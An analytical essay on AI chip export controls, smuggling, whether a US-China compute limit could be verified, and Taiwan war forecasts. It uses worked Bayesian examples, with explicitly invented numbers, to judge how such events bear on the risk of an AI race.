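In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried controlling AI models directly. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an order that required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. The department then authorised their release to certain trusted partners.

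Despite the order, Anthropic's later models, including Claude Fable 5.2, are available to the public. The November rule also removed the separate export classification for model weights that the diffusion rule had created. The United States therefore seems to have moved away from broad controls on models while strengthening those on chips.

The episode matters because an agreement to limit AI would have to restrain American companies, and chip export controls don't test whether the US government can do that. A government order took an American company's best models out of use at short notice. The order worked because the models ran on computers the company controlled. It would not have stopped people from using copies they had already downloaded. One company's compliance with an order about foreigners is weak evidence that the government would stop several companies from training new models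 when far more money is at stake.

### A limit that both governments wanted

Export controls and a mutual limit could fail in different ways. Every chip that gets through weakens an export control. A mutual limit fails if a country secretly gathers enough chips for a forbidden project, and one discovery might be enough to expose it. Suppose a secret project needs n large shipments and inspectors notice each with probability d, independently of the others. The chance that they miss them all is

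(1 − d)^n

If inspectors have a 25% chance of catching each shipment, which is Epoch AI's median guess, they have only a 5.6% chance of missing all ten shipments. If they have a 10% chance of catching each one, they have a 35% chance of missing all ten. Inspectors might therefore discourage cheating on an agreement even if they miss most smuggled chips.

The shipments would not be fully independent, because a government that hid the first one well would probably hide the rest well too. Discovery can also come too late. The American investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024 and was still under way in November 2026, and several generations of models could be trained in that time.

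At present, selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so only one of the two governments is trying to stop the trade. Under an agreement that both governments wanted, each would have reason to police its own companies but might also be tempted to cheat. A government can hide much more than a smuggler can, because it can build underground, keep its staff quiet and use chips from its own factories.

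American officials can't walk into a Chinese data centre and count the racks, but an agreement could give inspectors that right. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give each country leverage to demand inspections, and that AI systems could examine a site's code and report only whether the site was obeying the rules. That would protect trade secrets, although they call the idea speculative.

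Inspectors would also be looking for larger projects. The remote-access rule applies from about 760 H200s, while an agreement on frontier training could at first ignore anything smaller than tens of thousands of chips. Projects that large need buildings, power and cooling that satellites can see. The limit would have to come down as algorithms improved, and this advantage would shrink.

So the leaks should lower our confidence in a mutual limit only modestly. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the two governments could enforce one if both wanted it. Leaks this large seem fairly likely either way, given the small enforcement budget and China's opposition. Say their probability is 60% if a mutual limit would work and 80% if it would not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75, which lowers the observer's estimate from 50% to 43%. Someone who treated export controls as a direct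 test of a mutual limit might use 20% and 80% instead, and would end up at 20%.

### Leaks, scarcity and Chinese factories

Export controls can leak badly and still keep compute scarce. Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, or about 5% of the roughly 22 million worldwide. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips would raise China's share to about 8%, and the top of Epoch AI's range would raise it to about 13%.

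Prices also suggest that smugglers can't meet demand. Smuggled servers can cost 1.5 to 2 times the original price, according to Epoch AI, and a company that pays double can afford only half as many. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a server rack with Nvidia's B300 chips had jumped to $2.8 million by November 2026. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as buyers wanted, competition should have pushed these premiums down. McGuire also points out that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies complain that they lack compute.

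But not all of this scarcity comes from American controls. China has restricted imports of some chips that the United States allows. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States approved their sale in December 2025. Chinese companies also have less money to spend than their American rivals. Scarcity has also varied over time. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

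Of the properties that could make computing power governable, the concentration of its supply has held up best. McGuire says five companies make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment, all of them in the United States or allied countries. Chinese developers have trained most of their notable models on Western chips, and Huawei still makes only a small fraction of the AI compute that Nvidia does.

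If China learned to make advanced chips in large numbers, the United States would lose much of its power to limit Chinese AI unilaterally. A mutual limit could survive that better than an export control. Advanced chip factories are huge and few, so inspectors could count the chips leaving them if Beijing agreed. Without that agreement, the United States would have no equivalent of TSMC to pressure.

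Several observations over the next few years could help distinguish between these possibilities.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Black-market premiums collapse although legal imports stay low | Smugglers can supply most of what buyers want |
| Premiums rise and Chinese developers release models more slowly after February 2027 | The controls bind despite the leaks |
| Leaks continue at the same rate after a large increase in inspectors | Hardware is hard to track even with serious effort |
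| Location checks find nearly every chip where its owner declared it | Governments can track hardware that has the right features |
| Huawei's output grows much faster than Nvidia's, using Chinese memory | The United States is losing its choke point |

The premiums are ambiguous evidence, because they could also fall if Chinese companies ran short of money or Huawei's chips improved. The release schedules are ambiguous too, because American companies are trying to stop distillation at the same time.

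A small exchange of inspections between the two countries would test a mutual limit more directly than any of these, even if it covered just one data centre on each side. If inspectors found 300,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's Horinger campus, instead of the roughly 81,000 estimated from satellite images, we should have much less faith that anyone could verify an agreement by satellite.

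## Comparing a shortage, an export control and a war over Taiwan

TSMC's factories give the United States much of its power to limit other countries' compute, and a war over Taiwan could destroy them. Such a war would remove far more chips from the market than any shortage since 2020, and it would make the United States and China more hostile to each other than any export control has.

### What the world would lose

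Bloomberg Economics estimates, based on factory capacity in 2024, that Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, which process data instead of storing it. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) write in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* that Taiwan makes virtually all AI chips. TSMC's factory in Arizona began making chips for Nvidia in 2025, but it still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States can do without Taiwan to any meaningful degree before 2030.

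A blockade could stop exports without damaging the factories. Bloomberg Economics expects stocks of chips to run out within weeks, and exports might take months to restart after the blockade ended. A war would probably do lasting damage, because many military targets are near the factories, and cyberattacks or cut cables could disable the factories' power and water. A stock market crash could also leave AI developers without money for new data centres, even if they could get chips.

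Estimates of the recovery time range from 20 months to 15 years, and *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites both. The lower estimate is how long other firms would need to catch up with TSMC, and the higher is how long world production of microprocessors might stay at the level of the early 2000s. A new leading-edge factory takes four or five years, and much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers' knowledge, so 20 months looks too short. But TSMC now has a working factory in Arizona, which makes 15 years look too long.

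### How likely a war or a blockade is

On Metaculus, casens (2022), in *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, asked for the probability of an invasion by several dates. A related Metaculus question covers a blockade. Manifold, where people bet with play money, has similar markets, including Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*

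| Event | Period | Probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion | By 2028 | 10% | Metaculus, about November 2025 |
| Full-scale invasion | By the end of 2027 | 22% | Manifold |
| Full-scale invasion | Before 2030 | 32% or 37%, in two readings | Manifold |
| Full-scale blockade | By 2030 | 40% | Metaculus, about November 2025 |
| Full-scale blockade | By 2035 | 70% | Metaculus, about November 2025 |

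The blockade figures come from only 90 forecasters, and Bloomberg Economics disagrees with them. It considers both a war and a total blockade improbable over the next five years, and expects tension to rise without a major crisis. McGuire and Ottinger's *Formosa* is mainly about an invasion, and McGuire doubts that China would try a blockade first. A blockade might take months or years to work, and he thinks Chinese leaders would prefer to finish before other countries could respond. Senator Tammy Duckworth, however, thinks an economic blockade in 2028 is more likely than an invasion, and that China could present it as a maritime safety measure, according to Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026).

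An invasion in 2027 now looks less likely than it did when most of these forecasters answered. American officials think one before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). An anti-corruption campaign has set back China's armed forces, leaving only two active members on the seven-seat commission that runs them, and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) thinks China may be losing both the ability to attack and the sense of urgency. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, argues that many observers overstate the danger. But the American officials expect the risk to rise from 2028 if Taiwan's ruling party wins again, so the forecast for 2027 is lower partly because the risk has moved to later years.

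### Whether AI would be the cause

China has many reasons to attack Taiwan that are unrelated to AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that Chinese leaders may want to act before slower growth and an ageing population weaken the country, and that President Xi may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime. When the post appeared, some well-known forecasters expected superintelligence in the 2030s, so a war in the late 2020s could easily have come first. The post criticizes forecasts of AI progress for rarely accounting for this possibility. In one scenario, for example, China doesn't blockade Taiwan until 2034, and does so only because American cyberattacks have disrupted its AI projects.

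The reasons American officials gave in October 2026 support this argument, since they concern elections and military readiness. But it is now less clear that a war would come before advanced AI. Officials see the danger rising from 2028, and Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder is also in 2028. Chinese leaders have also had more time to notice AI, as the essay in *Qiushi* suggests.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick make the opposite argument, that Chinese fear of an American lead in AI could itself prompt an attack on Taiwan. American export controls have already kept many of the best chips from China, so it now has less to lose if a war stops Taiwan's chip production. This weakens the protection that many people used to think the chip industry gave Taiwan. The United States has a great deal to lose until factories elsewhere can replace Taiwan's. If Chinese leaders came to believe that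 the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, they would have a reason to attack before those factories were ready.

The argument fits a possible future better than it fits 2026, when Beijing put conditions on imports of the H200. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick themselves expect politics to matter most and note that Beijing may think predictions of AGI are overblown. Still, the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres removes another source of American chips, which gives China slightly less reason to protect TSMC.

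### Who would hold more compute afterwards

In a war over Taiwan, the United States would lose more chips than China, but it has about seven times as much AI compute to begin with, by Epoch AI's estimate. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the United States might keep much of this advantage, because China also depends on chips from Taiwan. Nvidia would almost certainly stop selling to China, and the American government would crack down on smuggling. The United States would still have Intel and TSMC's Arizona factory, although Arizona's chips would be of limited use until someone could package them outside Taiwan.

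*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* reaches a gloomier conclusion from a simulation that uses figures from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. In the simulation, an invasion cuts the leading American company's supply of new chips by a factor of 18. If China also steals one of the company's models, an invasion in March 2026 shrinks the American lead to three months, and one in November 2026 shrinks it to eight months. The author thinks this would leave little or no time to slow down and make AI safe.

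Both dates have passed without an invasion. The simulation's result depends largely on the assumption that the Chinese company's compute keeps growing about fivefold a year even after the invasion. That seems very optimistic, since China would have to rely on its own chips and Huawei makes far less AI compute than Nvidia.

A simpler calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Suppose the United States receives no new chips, and China starts with a seventh of American compute.

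| Growth in Chinese compute | Time until China draws level |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | 4.8 years |
| 2.2 times a year | 2.5 years |
| 5 times a year | 1.2 years |

If American supplies recovered after 20 months, China would catch up in time only at the fastest of these rates, but if recovery took 15 years, China would overtake the United States at any of them. The disagreement about who would hold more compute therefore comes mostly from different estimates of how quickly each country could build factories.

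A peace settlement could also change the answer. China might use a blockade to bargain for looser export controls or access to technology from TSMC or ASML. An American government that did not expect AGI soon might agree, and might welcome the new customers.

### One example with all three events

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the world is in one of two states. The United States and China are either racing to build powerful AI, with a probability of 60%, or coordinating to limit the danger, with a probability of 40%. The risk of catastrophe is 30% if they are racing and 10% if they are coordinating, so

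total risk = 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%

An accidental shortage is equally likely whether or not the countries are racing, so it leaves the probability of a race at 60%. An export control is twice as likely if they are racing as if they are not, and a war over Taiwan is six times as likely if they are racing.

For the war, the odds of a race rise from 1.5 to 9, which is a probability of 90%. Total risk becomes 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10%, or 28%.

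The shortage and the export control also delay powerful AI by two years each, and the war delays it by five. Each year of delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point.

| Event | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a race | Risk before counting the delay | Delay | Final risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 60% | 22% | | 22% |
| Shortage | 1 | 60% | 22% | 2 years | 21% |
| Export control | 2 | 75% | 25% | 2 years | 24% |
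| War | 6 | 90% | 28% | 5 years | 25.5% |

The war causes the longest delay and also leads to the highest risk estimate. Someone with the timing-only view would have subtracted 2.5 points for the war and ended at 19.5%.

The example's two-year delay is far longer than any recent shortage or control seems to have caused. With a three-month delay, the risk would be about 21.9% after the shortage and about 24.9% after the control. A more realistic delay therefore weakens the effect of timing but does not change the evidence about the race.

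A blockade could leave the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe higher than a war would. Suppose a blockade is four times as likely if the countries are racing as if they are not, but delays AI by only one year because the factories survive. The probability of a race then rises to about 86%, and the final risk is 26.6%. This estimate leaves out the enormous harm a war would do in other ways.

### What would reverse the result

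The export control and the war raise the estimate only for some inputs. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while holding the rest fixed.

| Input | Value in the example | The control lowers the estimate if the input is | The war lowers the estimate if the input is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by a year of delay | 0.5 points | above 1.5 points | above 1.2 points |
| Length of the delay | 2 years (control), 5 years (war) | above 6 years | above 12 years |
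| Likelihood ratio | 2 (control), 6 (war) | below 1.24 | below 1.76 |
| Extra risk if the countries are racing | 20 points | below 6.7 points | below 8.3 points |
| Initial probability of a race | 60% | above 89% or below 6% | above 85% or below 3% |

The value of a year's delay is probably the weakest of these inputs. At McAleese's rate of 1 point a year, the control and the war both leave the risk at 23%, still above the starting point. At the 2.9 points a year implied by the Metaculus forecasts, the risk is 19.2% after the control and 13.5% after the war. The war would then leave the lowest risk of the three events, because it causes the longest delay.

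But a year of delay is probably worth less during a war. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts secret government projects, attacks on data centres and little opportunity for safety research if leaders realised the importance of AGI during the fighting. If the extra years brought no progress on safety, the war would leave the risk at 28%. However, the two countries might sabotage each other's projects so badly that AGI arrived much later.

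The range of recovery times is also wide enough to reverse the result. If the war delayed AI by 20 months, the final risk would be about 27.2%. If it delayed AI by 15 years, the risk would be 20.5%, lower than without a war.

The initial probability matters because the war barely changes the estimate of someone who is already sure of a race. If they start at 95%, news of the war raises the probability of a race only to about 99%, which adds 0.8 points of risk, while the delay removes 2.5. So someone who was already confident of a race should treat the war as lowering the risk from AI, but someone who expected cooperation should not.

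### Counting the same evidence twice

If someone gave each of four rounds of American chip controls a likelihood ratio of 2 and multiplied them, the combined ratio would be 16. That would raise the probability of a race from 60% to 96% and total risk to 29.2% before counting any delay, so the controls would seem more alarming than a war.

Multiplying is correct only if the rounds are independent once we know whether the countries are racing, meaning that learning of one round wouldn't change our estimate of the chance of another. American export controls clearly don't meet this condition, since later rounds mostly repaired or extended earlier ones.

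Suppose all four rounds come from a single policy of keeping advanced chips from China. The probability that the American government has this policy is 80% if the countries are racing and 40% if they are coordinating. A government with the policy tightens the rules at every opportunity, and a government without it never does. The first round then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of racing, and so do all four rounds together, because the first is enough to show that the government has the policy.

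Real governments are less predictable, so later rounds should add a little evidence. If each round after the first has a 90% chance of happening when the countries are racing and an 80% chance when they are coordinating, its ratio is 1.125. The four rounds together have a ratio of about 2.8. The probability of a race rises to 81%, and total risk rises from 25% after one round to 26.2%.

A war over Taiwan would produce many events within days that look like strong evidence of a race to AGI. Bloomberg Economics assumes that the United States and China would stop all trade if they fought. A total ban on chip sales would then follow from the fighting whether or not either government cared about AGI, so an observer who had already updated on the war should give the ban a likelihood ratio close to 1.

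Forecasts of war can have the same problem. In October 2026, General Ronald Clark, who commands the US Army in the Pacific, confirmed that his forces were still preparing for 2027, which he called a deadline for readiness and not a prediction (ChinaTechNews' *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026)). The date became well known after Admiral Philip Davidson warned Congress in 2021 of a threat within six years. Clark was Davidson's chief of staff and helped prepare that testimony, so their statements are hardly independent. McGuire and Ottinger also couldn't tell whether a former head of the CIA and a former American commander in the region had arrived at 2027 independently. The prediction markets overlap too, since Manifold settles its market on an invasion before 2030 using Metaculus's result.

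### Revealing a race and causing one

A likelihood ratio measures only what an event shows about the world before it happened. Treating a war only as evidence that a race was already under way can therefore give a reasonable total for the wrong reason.

McGuire estimates a 25% chance of an invasion over the next ten years. If that is right, the ratio can be 6 only if the chance is 37.5% when the countries are racing and 6.25% when they are coordinating. That is plausible only if competition over AI would be a major cause of the war. If China would mostly be fighting for unification, the two figures might be 27% and 22%, and the ratio would be about 1.2. News of the war would then raise the probability that the countries had already been racing only slightly, from 60% to 65%.

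The war could still start a race. If it ended cooperation in 70% of the remaining cases, the probability of a race afterwards would be about 89%. Total risk before counting the delay would be 27.9%, almost the same as with a ratio of 6.

The two calculations lead to different conclusions about the past and about what people could have prevented. With a ratio of 6, the countries were probably racing all along, and most of the danger would have remained even without the war. With a ratio of 1.2, the war created most of the added danger. Someone who confused the two calculations might wrongly conclude that earlier summits and chip sales had been a pretence.

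An observer might also count the change twice, by choosing a ratio of 6 partly because wars make countries race and then adding a separate step for that race. That would raise the probability to 97% and the risk to 29.4%.

Even an accidental shortage could help cause a race, although it isn't evidence for or against one. Governments might hoard chips and suspect each other of hoarding. If that led to a race in one in eight cases where there would otherwise have been coordination, it would cancel the whole benefit of a two-year delay.

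McGuire and Ottinger treat an invasion purely as a cause. They define a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population by 2100, and start with a risk of 7% from AI and 3% from biological threats. They then assume that

- people could remove 40% of this combined risk
- 75% of that reduction would need international coordination
- 65% of the coordinated part would depend on cooperation between the United States and China.

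About 2 points of risk therefore depend on that cooperation. An invasion would cut the chance of cooperation by a third, which adds roughly 0.6 points. McGuire says these figures are made up to demonstrate the method.

Several commenters objected that the estimate leaves out chip supply, which they thought might matter more than anything it includes. One suggested that losing Taiwan's factories would delay AI by a couple of years, but China might have a larger share of advanced chips once the industry recovered. Another doubted that an invasion would harm cooperation on AI, since it might make a deal more likely.

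The delay left out of the estimate could be large enough to reverse it. AI accounts for seven-tenths of the combined risk, so it contributes about 0.45 percentage points of the increase. In the worked example, a year of delay removed about 2.3% of the total risk. The same proportion of a 7% risk is 0.16 percentage points, so a delay of just under three years would cancel the harm from lost cooperation. Some estimates of the chip industry's recovery time are shorter than that, and others are longer.

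Decisions made before a war would be the best evidence of whether the war had revealed a race or caused one. If Beijing ordered its AI companies to pool their chips a year before the first attack, a race was probably already under way. If it gave the order only after losing access to TSMC, the war more likely caused the race.
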